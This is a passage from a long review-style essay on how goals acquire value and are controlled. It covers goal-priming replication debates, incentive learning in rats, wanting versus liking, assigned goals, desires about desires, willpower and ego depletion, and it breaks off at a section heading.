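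Even a result that passed all these tests would not show that the goal was unconscious. A student who has just read "strive" and "succeed" may consciously decide to do well at the next puzzle and be unaware only that the words prompted her decision. To show that people pursue a goal without awareness, researchers would have to ask them what they are trying to do while they are doing it, and the question might itself make them aware of the goal.

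In 2014, Julie Huang and Bargh described goals as processes that can guide behaviour consciously or unconsciously, sometimes in contradictory directions. Ainslie replied in *Selfish goals must compete for the common currency of reward* (2014) that such goals still have to compete with one another for reward. On that view, a cue might bring a goal to mind, but whether the person pursues it would depend on how rewarding it is compared with the alternatives.

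### Whether goal priming replicates

In 2013, Christine Harris and colleagues repeated two of the 2001 experiments. In the first, with 98 people, those who had seen achievement words did slightly worse than the others. The second, with 66 people, also showed no sign of priming, even though it included a five-minute delay, which Bargh and colleagues had found to strengthen the effect.

Harris's two experiments found no effect, but they were too small to rule out a modest one. In 2016, Evan Weingarten and colleagues combined 133 studies in which people had incidentally seen words related to an action or goal, and found an average effect on behaviour of about 0.35 standard deviations. If that is the true size of the effect and the groups were equal, Harris's first experiment had only about a 40% chance of detecting it, and the second about 30%. Researchers would need about 130 people in each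 group for an 80% chance. Most of the original studies had far fewer, so many of them should have failed too. Their high rate of success suggests that failures often went unpublished.

Weingarten and colleagues also found stronger effects when people valued the primed goal, as we would expect if the words activated goals and not just responses. Gary Latham, who studies motivation at work, and his colleagues have reported that primed goals improve performance on average. In 2023, Dai and colleagues published a larger meta-analysis of 351 studies and found an average effect of 0.37. They concluded that priming is real and that researchers should now focus on explaining how it works.

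*Priming*, a critique on Replication Index, a blog about the reliability of psychological research, argues that the data of Dai and colleagues do not support this conclusion. Only three of the 224 reports they included described preregistered studies, in which researchers commit to their methods and analysis in advance. The average effect in those studies was about 0.02. After one correction for selective publication, the overall average was still 0.29, but such corrections depend on assumptions about which results went unpublished.

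The effects also varied greatly from study to study, so the average is a poor predictor of the next experiment's result. If the true effects average 0.37 with a standard deviation of 0.30, then 95% of them lie between about −0.2 and 1.0, and some primes have no effect or the opposite of the intended one. Replication Index objects that Dai and colleagues did not report such a range or identify any one procedure that reliably works.

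A more serious problem for the question of unconscious goals is that, even if the average effect is real, most of this research cannot show that it involves goals, or that people were unaware of them. About 84% of the effects came from primes that people could see, and only 38% came from studies in which researchers questioned participants carefully about what they had noticed. In 89% of the studies, researchers did not vary how much people valued the goal, and in 82% they included no task between the prime and the behaviour that could show whether the effect lasted. Varying the goal's value and adding such a task are two of the main ways to tell a primed goal from a primed response.

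Direct replications are better evidence than averages of published studies, because researchers usually report them whatever the result. Erik Mac Giolla and colleagues reviewed 70 close replications of social priming, a broader category that includes goal priming. In 18 of them, the team included an original author, and the average effect was 0.40. In the other 52, which were independent, the average was 0.002. Twelve of the 18 found a significant effect in the expected direction, compared with none of the 52.

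Defenders of priming can reply that the original authors know how to make a delicate procedure work. For example, a word that suggests achievement to students in one country may mean little to students in another. Dai and colleagues make a similar point about the preregistered studies, which were few and may have differed from the originals. These explanations are possible, but they would have to account for an average effect of almost exactly zero across 52 attempts by many teams. The original authors may also have had more freedom, or more reason, to find the result they expected. If their skill explains the difference, they should be able to write instructions that let an independent team obtain the effect.

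The best reply is an experiment that does replicate. In 2016, Keith Payne and colleagues reported six studies, with 988 people, of a gambling game in which players repeatedly chose whether to bet or pass. A word related to one of the options appeared just before each choice. When it was unclear which option was better, the words influenced players' choices, even after a warning to ignore them and, in one study, even though the words were hidden. This design compares each person's choices after different words, which makes it much more sensitive than comparing two groups once. But a word about betting may just favour one of the two responses. The players presumably wanted to win money throughout, so the experiment is better evidence that cues can affect means than that they can set goals.

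### Reward, cues and final ends

Past reward is better supported than unnoticed cues as an explanation of how goals are selected without deliberation. Cushman and Morris found their effect in several experiments, and Morris and colleagues found theirs with both familiar meals and arbitrary months, including in preregistered studies. Each effect also follows from a model that predicts which choice should change. But much of this work comes from one group of collaborators, the effect on which months came to mind was small, and Ballard's team found only some of the effects that a habit of pursuing goals should produce. An independent group could usefully repeat the game with the green state. Independent groups have repeated many of the experiments on unnoticed cues, and the effects have mostly disappeared.

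Neither line of research shows that people acquire final ends unconsciously. The participants who aimed for blue did so in a game played for reward, and nothing suggests that they came to care about blue for its own sake. In the thirst study, the hidden words affected only people who already wanted a drink. The handgrip experiment comes closest to creating a new want, because pairing effort with pleasant words seems to have made effort more attractive, but it measured only a few squeezes in one session. The idea of visiting her sister may have come to the woman unbidden on Monday because earlier visits had gone well, but they had gone well partly because she was already fond of her sister.

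## Where the value of a goal comes from

Visits to her sister could acquire a high stored value only because something about them counted as good. A stored value sums up past reward but does not explain why one outcome is rewarding and another is not. Food is worth more to an animal when it is hungry, but in rats, hunger changes how hard an animal works for a particular food only after it has eaten that food while hungry. People can also treat a meaningless picture as a success because someone has asked them to.

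### Learning what an outcome is worth

On holiday in Sicily, the psychologist Anthony Dickinson ate watermelon for the first time, in a market square in Palermo, and found it delicious. That evening he was sick from drinking too much red wine. A couple of days later he was thirsty and walked back to the square for more watermelon, but when he tasted it, it disgusted him. Dickinson and Balleine, in a chapter of *Pleasures of the Brain*, explain that sickness easily creates an aversion to a new flavour, even one tasted hours earlier. Dickinson had therefore acquired an aversion to the watermelon and not to the wine, which he already knew. But he still wanted watermelon until he tasted it again.

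In 1991, Balleine and Dickinson repeated the episode with rats. Thirsty rats learned in a single session to press a lever for sugar water, which was new to them, and the experimenters then gave them an injection that upset their stomachs. When the rats could press again, without receiving any sugar water, they pressed as readily as if they had never been ill. A second group had the same training and injection, but tasted the sugar water in a separate cage before the test. These rats showed little interest in the lever. Both groups had an aversion, but only the second had been able to discover it before the test. In the devaluation tests described earlier, experimenters usually pair the food with illness several times, so the rats discover the aversion during those pairings.

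Hunger works the same way. *On the origin of the reward function* (Rigoli, 2025) describes an experiment in which Balleine trained hungry rats to press for food, then let some of them eat until they were full. When pressing produced no food, the full rats pressed as often as the hungry ones. When it did produce food, the full rats stopped after a few trials. Dickinson and colleagues later replicated the finding that a loss of hunger has no detectable effect unless the rats have already eaten the food in that state. Likewise, rats that learn to press when they are not hungry do not press more when hungry until they have eaten the food in that state.

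*The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward* (Burton and Balleine, 2022) reports similar results for warmth, sex and the effects of drugs. In one experiment, hungry rats earned dry pellets with one action and liquid sugar with another. When the experimenters made them thirsty instead, the rats worked more for the liquid only if they had previously drunk it while thirsty. *Orbital frontal cortex updates state-induced value change for decision-making* describes the same kind of learning in mice.

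Dickinson and Balleine (1994), in *Motivational control of goal-directed action*, call this process incentive learning, in which an animal learns how much an outcome is worth in a given bodily state by experiencing the outcome in that state. The lecture slides *An Interface Problem* quote their conclusion that goal-directed actions are "liberated from the tyranny of primary motivation". What an animal pursues is loosely connected to its bodily needs, so the two can be mismatched for a while, as they were in Palermo.

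### Whether the feeling has to be conscious

Dickinson and Balleine explain incentive learning by supposing that two systems control behaviour. A reflex system responds directly to the state of the body. For example, a rat normally rejects a very salty solution, but after losing salt it accepts the solution at the first taste. A planning system represents outcomes and what they are worth, but has no direct access to bodily needs. They propose that conscious feeling connects the two. When the rat tastes the sugar water again, its reflex system produces nausea. The rat feels the nausea while perceiving the sugar water, so the planning system lowers the worth it assigns to the sugar water.

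If so, changing a rat's reaction to a taste should change how much the rat later works for it. In 1995, Balleine and colleagues gave rats an antinausea drug, ondansetron, just before they tasted the sugar water again. These rats later pressed more readily than rats that had tasted it without the drug. In another experiment, rats ate a pleasant food after an injection of midazolam, which strengthens rats' reactions to food they enjoy. They later pressed more for that food than rats that had not eaten it under the drug.

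Ondansetron made no difference when the rats received it only for the lever-pressing test. This counts against Antonio Damasio's somatic marker hypothesis, on which an animal avoids a bad outcome because thinking of it brings back some of the bad feeling. If nausea had been keeping the rats from pressing, they should have pressed more on the drug. They seem to have set the value when they tasted the sugar water, and then used it without feeling the nausea again.

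These experiments are good evidence that a rat's reaction to an outcome sets the outcome's value, but not that the rat has to feel the reaction. A drug that prevents nausea presumably prevents both the feeling and the unconscious processes that produce it. A signal can also carry information without being felt. A factory sensor converts the pressure in a tank into a number that a computer can use, and nobody supposes that the sensor feels the pressure. Dickinson and Balleine concede that an unconscious signal could have set the outcome's value. Their main reason for preferring a conscious link is that pleasure and pain would otherwise have no function. That makes their theory attractive to anyone who thinks feelings must have a function, but it is not evidence that feelings set the value of outcomes.

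People might provide a better test because they can report their feelings. In 2005, Piotr Winkielman and colleagues showed people happy or angry faces too briefly for them to notice. Thirsty people poured and drank more of a fruit drink after the happy faces, but did not report feeling better. This suggests that an emotional reaction can affect how attractive something is without a conscious feeling. But the study relied on priming, and independent teams have often failed to repeat priming results.

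The theory fits neither of the two main views of conscious control. If it is correct, a conscious state helped to set the value of a goal and so changed what Dickinson pursued, which the means-only view would not predict. But he did not decide to feel disgusted, and he could not have made the watermelon delicious again at will. Dickinson and Balleine add that once an outcome has a value, the processes that use that value to choose actions can be unconscious. This is almost the opposite of the goals-only view, on which consciousness matters most when a person specifies a goal.

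### Wanting without liking

People usually want what they like, but Berridge, Robinson and Aldridge divide reward into three parts that can occur separately: "liking", the pleasure an outcome produces; "wanting", the pull of a reward or a cue for it; and learning what predicts what. Berridge explains that wanting in the ordinary sense involves having an explicit goal in mind and feeling a desire for it, whereas "wanting" in quotation marks requires neither.

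Researchers measure "liking" in rats by their face and mouth movements, which differ for sweet and bitter tastes. They measure "wanting" by how strongly an animal approaches a reward or works for it, especially when a cue for the reward appears. In 2003, Susana Peciña and colleagues found that mice with unusually high levels of dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, "wanted" sweet rewards more than other mice but did not "like" them more. Cindy Wyvell and Kent Berridge had earlier injected rats with amphetamine, which raises dopamine, in the nucleus accumbens, the main part of the ventral striatum. The rats then worked harder than usual when a cue for sugar appeared, but showed no more signs of pleasure when they tasted sugar. Drugs that block dopamine weaken the effect of such cues but leave the facial reactions intact. Stimulating opioid receptors in a small part of the nucleus accumbens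 does increase "liking".

"Wanting" also responds to bodily needs without incentive learning. In experiments that *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* describes, rats drank a bitter or sour liquid mixed with salt, and the experimenters then made them salt-deficient. The rats sought out the bitter or sour taste even without salt in it, although they had never tasted salt while deficient. According to *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, this kind of effect follows from Frederick Toates's suggestion in the 1980s that a cue's attraction, like the pleasantness of the reward itself, depends on the animal's present bodily state.

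A need can therefore affect behaviour by immediately making a cue more attractive, or by changing the value of a goal after the animal has experienced the outcome. These effects can conflict. The smell of coffee might draw a woman towards the machine even though drinking coffee is not her goal, and in addiction such a pull can become a craving.

Dickinson and Balleine see their theory as completing Berridge's. They think "wanting" mainly drives habits, and cite a study by Peter Holland in which a cue for food had more influence on rats' lever pressing as the pressing became more habitual. They also object that "liking" has no function in Berridge's theory, whereas in theirs the planning system uses it to determine what a goal is worth.

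Some outcomes become attractive only because they have accompanied something else. Rigoli describes an experiment by John Parkinson and colleagues in which rats learned that a cue came before a sugar solution. The experimenters then paired the sugar with illness, but the rats still pressed a lever that produced the cue alone. Rigoli concludes that the cue had become an end in itself, because the rats could hardly have been seeking it to get a food that now made them sick. He suggests that people may come to value money in the same way, and that this saves effort, since pursuing something that usually leads to good results is simpler than working out each time whether it will.

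The experiment shows that the cue's appeal no longer depended on the sugar's present value, but it is less clear that the cue had become a final end. Rats eventually stop working for such a cue if no reward ever follows it, and its appeal could have been a stored value left over from training, like that of coffee after the milk has gone off. Rigoli replies that such a value can enter the reward function. If so, the line between a stored value and an end is less sharp than reinforcement learning usually makes it.

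Goals may get their value from novelty as well as from bodily needs. Mannella, Gurney and Baldassarre (2013), in *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals*, propose that the hippocampus gives value to whatever is new, the amygdala gives value to things such as food, and the nucleus accumbens combines these values on a single scale and helps to select a goal. This is a hypothesis drawn from earlier studies, but it would explain why an animal explores even when it needs nothing.

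### Giving value to an arbitrary goal

All these processes attach value to an outcome before the animal pursues it, but adopting a goal may also create value. *Goal-Driven Cognition in the Brain* (2014) proposes that people weigh costs and benefits carefully while choosing a goal, but once committed, they mainly value progress towards it. For example, a hiker might doubt at breakfast whether a summit is worth the climb, but by noon care mainly about reaching it.

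In *Executive Function Assigns Value to Novel Goal-Congruent Outcomes*, McDougle, Ballard and colleagues (2022) tested whether a goal alone can make an outcome rewarding, using abstract pictures that nobody already cared about. People learned which responses to make either from familiar rewards or from new pictures that they had been told to treat as goals. They learned from the pictures in much the same way, and brain scans showed reward-like signals in regions that depend on dopamine. An earlier version of the paper, *Executive modulation of brain reward systems endows goals with value*, reports that people who learned well from the pictures tended to do well on a separate test of executive function, the ability to hold information in mind and use it to direct behaviour, so treating an arbitrary picture as a success seems to take some mental effort.

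A goal can also reverse the value of things people already like or dislike. Earlier studies had found that people choose faster when all their options are attractive, and that activity in a network of brain regions, including the ventral striatum, increases with the value of the options. Researchers thought both effects reflected reward, but they had nearly always asked people to choose the option they liked best, so the most rewarding option was also the one that best suited the task.

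Frömer, Dean Wolf and Shenhav (2019), in *Goal congruency dominates reward value in accounting for behavioral and neural correlates*, separated an option's reward value from its fit with the goal by sometimes asking people to choose the worst option. Two groups of 30 people rated how much they would like to have various products, on a scale from 0 to 10. They then saw the products in sets of four and chose the one they most preferred in some blocks and the one they least preferred in others.

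For example, suppose someone has rated the products in one set 9, 8, 8 and 7, and those in another 3, 2, 2 and 1. In both sets, the best product is about 1.3 points above the average of the rest and the worst is about 1.3 points below it, so the choices should be equally difficult. If attractive options speed people up, she should choose faster from the first set whether she is looking for the best product or the worst. If people choose faster when the options fit their goal, she should be faster with the first set when looking for the best product and faster with the second when looking for the worst.

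People's choices followed the second pattern. The effect of the instruction was almost perfectly symmetrical, and once the researchers controlled for fit with the goal, the attractiveness of the set had no detectable effect on speed. The result was the same when other participants always chose the worst product, and when people's choices determined which product they would receive.

The second group made their choices in a brain scanner. When activity in the value network reflected a comparison between products, it tracked how much better the chosen product suited the goal, rather than how much more the person liked it. However, activity in the network also depended on how attractive the whole set was, regardless of the instruction, and so did people's ratings of how much they liked each set. Looking for the worst product changed which product people should choose, but it did not make them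 like bad products.

### From a goal held in mind to a stored rule

If people have to keep a goal in mind to recognise success, they have less capacity for working out how to succeed. In *Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning*, Molinaro and Collins (2026) propose that practice can remove this burden. At first, a person holds the goal in working memory and compares each outcome with it. If her goals have enough in common, she gradually replaces them with a simple rule for recognising success (a "compressed reward function"). The rule passes into long-term memory, and she can then apply it automatically. A beginner at chess might aim for particular winning positions, such as a queen on a certain square, then learn to aim for control of the centre, and eventually see at a glance that a position is good.

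They tested this in six experiments. In the basic task, students learned by trial and error which of three keys went with each of six images. In some blocks, a correct answer earned a point. In other blocks, two abstract pictures appeared before each image, one labelled as the goal and the other as the nongoal. A correct answer then produced the goal picture. Students also had to press a separate key to "collect" a point or a goal picture, which showed whether they had recognised it.

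The first experiment varied how many pairs of pictures appeared in a block, from one to four. Only one pair mattered on any trial, and its labels were on the screen just before the choice, so students never had to remember the others. But the 54 students included in the analysis learned less well when there were more pairs. They also learned less well from a single pair than from points, although they recognised goal pictures as accurately as points. Molinaro and Collins think the students were trying to keep the whole set of goals in mind to find a general rule.

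But students also saw each picture less often when there were more of them, and may have confused them. The second experiment, with 51 students, therefore used eight figures in every goal block, four of them goals. Each figure was one of two shapes, one of two colours, and either full or empty. In "compressible" blocks, one feature was enough to identify a goal. In "incompressible" blocks, students needed all three. The goals might be a full orange diamond, a full green circle, an empty green diamond and an empty orange circle. If s is 1 for a diamond, c is 1 for orange and f is 1 for full, and each is otherwise 0, the two reward functions could be:

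compressible: r = f

incompressible: r = 1 if s + c + f is odd, and 0 if it is even

In the incompressible case, a student who knows only one or two features has no information about whether she has succeeded. The formula is short, but people are unlikely to find or apply it quickly, so most students probably had to remember the four goals separately. On average, they chose the correct key about 8 percentage points more often in the compressible blocks. They were also better at recognising goals in those blocks, but the difference in learning remained after the researchers accounted for failures of recognition.

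A model of the students' choices suggests that goal pictures made it harder to learn from an outcome, not harder to choose on the basis of what students had learned. The model updates the value of each response by the same rule as the stored value of the spoiled coffee, but with an adjustable learning rate, α, in place of 0.1. It fitted best when α differed between types of block. Suppose α is 0.3 for points and 0.2 for pictures, and each of the three keys starts with a value of 1/3. After three correct answers, the value of the correct key would be 0.77 with points but only 0.66 with pictures.

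Students' speed at collecting rewards also supports the theory. Someone who applies a stored rule should recognise a goal quickly. Between the first and second halves of the experiment, the average time to collect a reward in goal blocks fell from 422 to 316 milliseconds, and it fell more in the compressible blocks. Students who were nearly as fast with goals as with points also learned nearly as well from goals as from points. However, good learning could have caused the speed, because a student who has learned the right key expects to see the goal and may therefore respond faster.

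The other four experiments tested alternative explanations:

| | What the researchers changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 3 | New goal pictures on every trial | Students recognised the goals well but learned less than from points |
| Experiment 4 | The same goal pictures throughout | Learning started out worse than with points, then became about as good |
| Experiment 5 | How often each goal picture appeared, with too many goals to hold in mind | More repetition did not help |
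| Experiment 6 | Whether a picture kept the same label or switched between goal and nongoal | Students learned less when labels switched |

Switching the labels made a difference, which it should not have done if people could attach value to any picture without effort. More repetition did not help in the fifth experiment, although it should have if a picture simply became more valuable each time it appeared with success. Compression explains both results, but the evidence is stronger for some steps of the process than for others. The researchers inferred the role of working memory from the effect of having more goals. They did not directly interfere with it, for example by making students remember numbers during the task. They also did not test whether the rule had reached long-term memory or ask students whether they were aware of using one, and they have no detailed model of how people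 find it.

Compression can also change what a person pursues. Molinaro and Collins connect their results with "value capture", the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's term for adopting a simple measure in place of the richer value it was meant to represent. Someone who wants to be healthy may start counting her steps because steps are easy to recognise as progress. If she then walks around her bedroom at midnight to reach 10,000 when sleep would be healthier, she is putting the step count ahead of her health.

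### Goals and the way people represent experience

Reinforcement learning usually keeps the description of a situation separate from the reward function. In *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025) argue that a goal shapes both. They take the idea partly from Dharmakīrti, a Buddhist philosopher of about the seventh century, who held that people group things by the purpose they serve. A thirsty person, for example, groups a mug and a glass as cups because she can drink from either.

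They define a goal as a set of preferences over probability distributions of experiences, because the same plan can turn out in different ways. Distributions that are equally preferred under the goal belong to the same "telic state", from the Greek for an end or purpose. Suppose a woman can walk to the park by four routes, two of which pass her favourite café. If she only wants to reach the park, all four routes belong to one telic state. If she also wants a coffee on the way, they divide into two, because she now has a reason to notice which routes pass the café.

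This is a theoretical framework, and the park is an illustration rather than an experiment. The framework fits the results on compression, since students who had to find full figures could ignore colour and shape. If the framework is right, adopting a goal changes both the value a person attaches to an outcome and which outcomes she treats as different, which affects what she can learn from them. A conscious decision to get a coffee could then influence the unconscious learning that follows, though Amir and colleagues do not claim that goals have to be conscious.

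### Why people accept the goal

These experiments show that people can decide, on request, what will count as success, and that their learning and parts of their brains' reward systems adjust accordingly. This is a form of control over goal valuation, and it probably starts consciously, because the participants had to understand the instructions. A student can start pursuing a purple picture as soon as she reads the word "goal", whereas a rat has to taste sugar water again to learn that it is no longer worth having.

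A defender of the means-only view can accept all of this. The students took part for course credit, and may also have wanted to do well or to help the researchers. Producing the goal picture was a means to those ends. It worked like a reward within the task, but the students had a reason to treat it as one only because they already wanted something else. The experiments do not show where that want came from or whether the students could have changed it. Molinaro and Collins acknowledge that they studied only simple goals they had assigned, and that goals people set for themselves might work differently. But even a self-imposed goal, such as learning ten new words a day, usually serves some further purpose.

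In the fourth experiment, students started with no preference between goal and nongoal pictures but came to prefer the goal pictures as the task went on. Pursuing something for an external reason may therefore leave people with some liking for the thing itself, as it did for the man who took up running to lose weight. The students' preference could also be a stored value that would soon fade. Researchers could test this by telling students that the task was over and their credit secure, then checking a week later whether they would still make an effort to look at the goal pictures.

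## Resisting and reshaping a desire

The students who learned to pursue abstract pictures had no reason to resist the goal the researchers gave them. But people also want things they would rather not want. For example, a man who gave up smoking a month ago may crave a cigarette when a friend offers him one, although he has decided never to smoke again.

A smoker who wants to resist a craving could leave it as it is and block the action, for example by keeping his hands in his pockets. He could weaken the craving, perhaps by thinking about his lungs. Or he could have prevented it by staying inside with the non-smokers. The last two options change what he wants, at least for a while, rather than only what he does.

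Cravings are hard to deal with because they respond little to reasons. Dill and Holton (2014), in *The Addict in Us all*, contrast them with the desire for a new gadget, which fades when the reviews are terrible. Learning that cigarettes are deadly doesn't make a craving for them fade. Dill and Holton attribute cravings to the "wanting" system described earlier. Cravings also differ from habits such as nail-biting, which people can often stop once they notice what they are doing, because noticing a craving doesn't make it go away.

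### Desires about desires

In 1971, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished first-order desires, such as the desire for a cigarette, from second-order desires, which are desires about one's own desires. The man outside the restaurant has a second-order desire if he wishes he did not crave cigarettes. Frankfurt was most interested in second-order volitions, in which a person wants a particular desire to be the one that moves him to act. As an example of a second-order desire that is not a volition, he imagined a doctor who wants to crave a drug so that he can understand his patients, but does not want to take it.

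Frankfurt used the distinction to compare people who take the same drug because of the same craving. An unwilling addict wants to act on his desire to stay clean, and feels defeated when he gives in to the craving. A willing addict is happy to have the craving. A "wanton" has no preference about which of his desires he acts on. In Frankfurt's view, the unwilling addict does not take the drug of his own free will, because the desire that moves him is not the one he wants to act on.

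Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a desire about a desire is still a desire, so he saw no clear reason why it should have any special authority. He thought the important conflict was between what a person wants and what they judge worth doing.

Whoever is right, a person can want to lose a desire without being able to. The man might wish for years that he did not crave cigarettes and still crave them. Even if he lost the craving, he might not have changed a final end, since he probably wants to lose it in order to stay healthy.

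### The puzzle of willpower

It is not obvious how anyone could resist a desire while it is their strongest. Sripada (2012), in *How is Willpower Possible?*, starts from the Law of Desire, a principle that many philosophers accept. According to this principle, if a person most wants to do something and believes they are free to do it, they will do it if they do anything intentionally. This seems to leave no role for willpower, since a person who most wants to smoke will take the cigarette without trying to stop, and one who most wants to stay off cigarettes will refuse without needing willpower.

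Jeanette Kennett and Michael Smith respond that self-control need not be an action. The man may simply happen to think of the tar in his lungs, perhaps because he has trained himself to have such thoughts, and this may weaken his craving. He does not have to want to have the thought.

Alfred Mele thinks self-control can be an action, as long as it does not compete directly with smoking. A man reaching for a cigarette, for example, can tell himself to stop. His desire to say this only has to be stronger than his desire not to, which may be weak. If he usually obeys such commands, the balance of his desires may change before he lights up.

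Sripada argues that both accounts leave out the most demanding kind of willpower. He imagines Mike, who is terrified of dogs, sitting on his boss's sofa while a large Labrador paws at his legs. For several minutes, Mike wants more than anything to run away, but he makes a continuous effort to stay and never begins to get up. Kennett and Smith would have to treat this effort as something that happens to him. Mele's account better fits a case in which Mike starts to flee and then stops himself.

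To explain Mike's behaviour, Sripada divides motivation into an emotional system, which produces fears and cravings, and a deliberative system, which weighs reasons. Willpower is an action that only the deliberative system can start. Whether the man outside the restaurant tries to resist therefore depends on the motives within his deliberative system, and his craving does not count against trying, however strong it is. If he does try, separate regulatory processes suppress the craving or stop him from acting on it.

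In this way, a weaker desire can defeat a stronger one. Sripada compares this to operating a forklift. A man who wants to raise a heavy load needs only enough motivation to press a button, because the machine supplies the power. Similarly, if someone secretly gave the smoker a pill that impaired his regulatory processes, he might fail even though he tried as hard as he did yesterday and his desire to stay off cigarettes was no weaker.

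The craving can still affect the outcome. It may be too strong for the regulatory processes to hold back, or the man may expect to fail and decide not to try. He may also accept the cigarette before thinking about it.

Sripada supports his account with brain-imaging studies in which participants viewed upsetting pictures and tried to calm their reactions only when cued. They succeeded, which shows that people can regulate emotions deliberately. But the participants presumably wanted to follow the instructions, so the studies don't show that people can oppose their strongest desire.

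Sripada's other main example is exposure therapy, in which people with phobias face what they fear without trying to reduce the fear. A patient who is afraid of heights might spend most of an hour near a drop, rating his distress at 70 to 80 out of 100. Sripada thinks the patient's strongest desire throughout is to get away. But the patient could leave and does not, so perhaps his desire to recover is even stronger.

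The disagreement is partly about how to measure the strength of a desire. If the strongest desire is by definition the one a person acts on, nobody can resist their strongest desire. Sripada instead measures strength by the effects a desire has on its own, such as how much it holds a person's attention and how attractive it makes its object seem. By that measure, the patient's fear may well be stronger than his wish to recover.

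### An argument that such control is impossible

In *Is Synchronic Self-Control Possible?*, Haas draws on research into decision-making to argue that no one can resist their strongest desire. According to this research, at least three systems evaluate a person's options. A hardwired system makes the person automatically approach rewards and avoid punishments, a habitual system relies on stored values, and a deliberative system works out consequences. Each partly evaluates the options and estimates how accurate its evaluation is likely to be. The system with the highest expected accuracy then takes over, and the others switch off.

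Suppose the man's habitual system favours taking the cigarette and his deliberative system favours refusing it. He smokes if the habitual system takes over and refuses if the deliberative system does, but if he refuses, he now values refusing most. He does not act against his strongest desire in either case.

Haas also objects that Sripada provides no rule for settling disagreements between his two systems. Without such a rule, the man might try to take the cigarette and refuse it at the same time.

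The argument requires the losing systems to switch off completely, but some of the evidence described earlier makes this doubtful. People's choices in the spaceship game mixed planning with stored values. In the study by Wagner's team, a practised sequence still influenced people even though they usually followed their goal. Haas allows the systems to exchange information before one takes over, which might explain some of this. But a man who refuses a cigarette often still craves it, as we would expect if the craving still had some influence. That influence would not prove Sripada right either, since the man may act on whichever combination of influences is strongest.

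For conscious control, the practical difference between the two accounts is smaller than it looks. Haas accepts that people can control very strong desires, and suggests that they will do it better if they understand how their decision systems compete. On both accounts, then, the man can refuse a cigarette he badly wants. The accounts differ over whether smoking was still his strongest desire when he refused.

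### Resolve, suppression and habit

The psychiatrist George Ainslie explains willpower without assuming that reason has its own source of power. In his account, all of a person's motives compete for expected reward, and resisting temptation is hard because people value rewards much more when they are close. He distinguishes two ways of dealing with this. Suppression means keeping attention away from the temptation or refusing to reconsider the decision. Resolve means seeing the present choice as a test of how one will choose in future.

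Experiments on people and other animals suggest that the value of a reward falls with delay along a hyperbolic curve:

value = A / (1 + kD)

Here A is the size of the reward, D is the delay and k is the person's impatience. Suppose smoking the cigarette is worth 4 immediately, refusing it brings benefits worth 10 two days later, and k is 1 per day. Three days before the offer, smoking is worth 4/4 = 1 and refusing is worth 10/6 = 1.7, so the man plans to refuse. When his friend holds out the packet, smoking is worth 4 and refusing is worth only 10/3 = 3.3, so he now prefers to smoke.

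The result changes if he sees himself as choosing for five days at once, with one cigarette each day:

smoking every day: 4 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5) = 9.1

never smoking: 10 × (1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5 + 1/6 + 1/7) = 10.9

Never smoking is now the better option, even though the first cigarette is available immediately. If value fell by the same proportion each day instead, adding up the choices would not change his preference.

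However, an even more attractive plan is to smoke today and never again, which is worth 4 + 10 × (1/4 + 1/5 + 1/6 + 1/7) = 11.6. Resolve works only if the man doesn't believe he would stick to this plan. If he thinks that smoking today shows he will probably smoke tomorrow as well, he has to choose between the two series, and he refuses to smoke.

Ainslie and his colleague John Monterosso illustrate this with a thought experiment. Suppose an angel tells a smoker that he will smoke a packet a day from tomorrow, whatever he does now. He then has little reason to refuse a cigarette today. The same is true if the angel tells him instead that he will never smoke again after today. Refusing seems worth the effort only if he thinks his present choice affects, or at least predicts, his future ones.

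This avoids the puzzle of willpower, because once the man counts everything at stake, he most wants to refuse. It also fits the means-only view. He has found a way of looking at the choice that gives more weight to benefits he already cared about, without acquiring a new final end.

Ainslie considers suppression useful but unstable. The man can look away from the packet for a minute, but sooner or later he will reconsider. Suppression can also help a person give in to temptation, as when a smoker pushes the thought of cancer out of his mind while he lights up. This conflicts with Sripada's claim that willpower serves only a person's considered judgment. Sripada rightly finds it absurd to imagine a dieter gritting his teeth and ordering himself to eat cake. Pushing away an unwelcome thought to enjoy a cigarette is much more familiar, although Sripada could deny that this counts as willpower.

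After many refusals, the man may turn down cigarettes without thinking. Ainslie considers this good habit a result of resolve, not a separate source of control. One exception makes no difference to a habit like putting on his left shoe first, but if he smokes once without a good excuse, he may lose the confidence that he has given up, which kept the habit going.

Several findings fit this account. People who lapse after giving up smoking, drinking or overeating often lose faith in their ability to resist and then relapse further. In one experiment, alcoholics craved alcohol when they believed they had drunk some, whether or not they had. Reuven Dar and colleagues studied flight attendants, who cannot smoke on board, and Orthodox Jews who give up cigarettes for the Sabbath. Neither group craved cigarettes during these periods, though both had strong cravings the rest of the time. Certainty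 that they would not smoke may have removed the temptation, but a plane also has fewer reminders of smoking.

Direct tests have been less convincing. Letting people choose between whole series of rewards had only modest effects on their patience. In another experiment, 200 adults did long, boring tasks a week apart and showed little awareness that their behavior the first time might predict their behavior the second. But nobody had asked them to control themselves, so they may not have thought of the tasks as a test of their resolve.

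### Whether willpower runs out

If willpower is a separate capacity, using it might exhaust it. Roy Baumeister and colleagues proposed that all self-control draws on a single limited resource, and called its exhaustion ego depletion. In a typical experiment, people who have just done something that requires self-control give up sooner on an unrelated task than people who have not. Dill and Holton treat such results as evidence that people's actions depend on their capacity for self-control as well as on the strength of their desires.

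Large replications have found a much smaller effect than the early studies did. In 2010, Martin Hagger and colleagues combined 198 tests and found an average effect of 0.62 standard deviations. In 2016, Hagger coordinated a replication in 23 laboratories with 2,141 people, which found an effect of 0.04. Defenders of the theory objected that the first task had not been demanding enough. Kathleen Vohs, who had helped develop the theory, then led a study in 36 laboratories with 3,531 people, which found an effect of 0.06. Neither result was reliably different from zero. A third project, in 12 laboratories, found a reliable effect of about 0.10.

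Other results make the idea of a limited resource less plausible. People who merely expect a demanding task show the same drop in self-control as people who have completed one. Koi (2026), in *Attention and self-control*, adds that apparent depletion is hard to distinguish from ordinary tiredness. A man may well find it harder to refuse a cigarette at the end of a long day, but the experiments give little reason to think he has used up a supply of willpower.

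Dill and Holton's argument therefore loses much of its support. They also use evidence that doesn't depend on ego depletion, from people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead, who seem to have lost some of their self-control.

### Thinking a craving away

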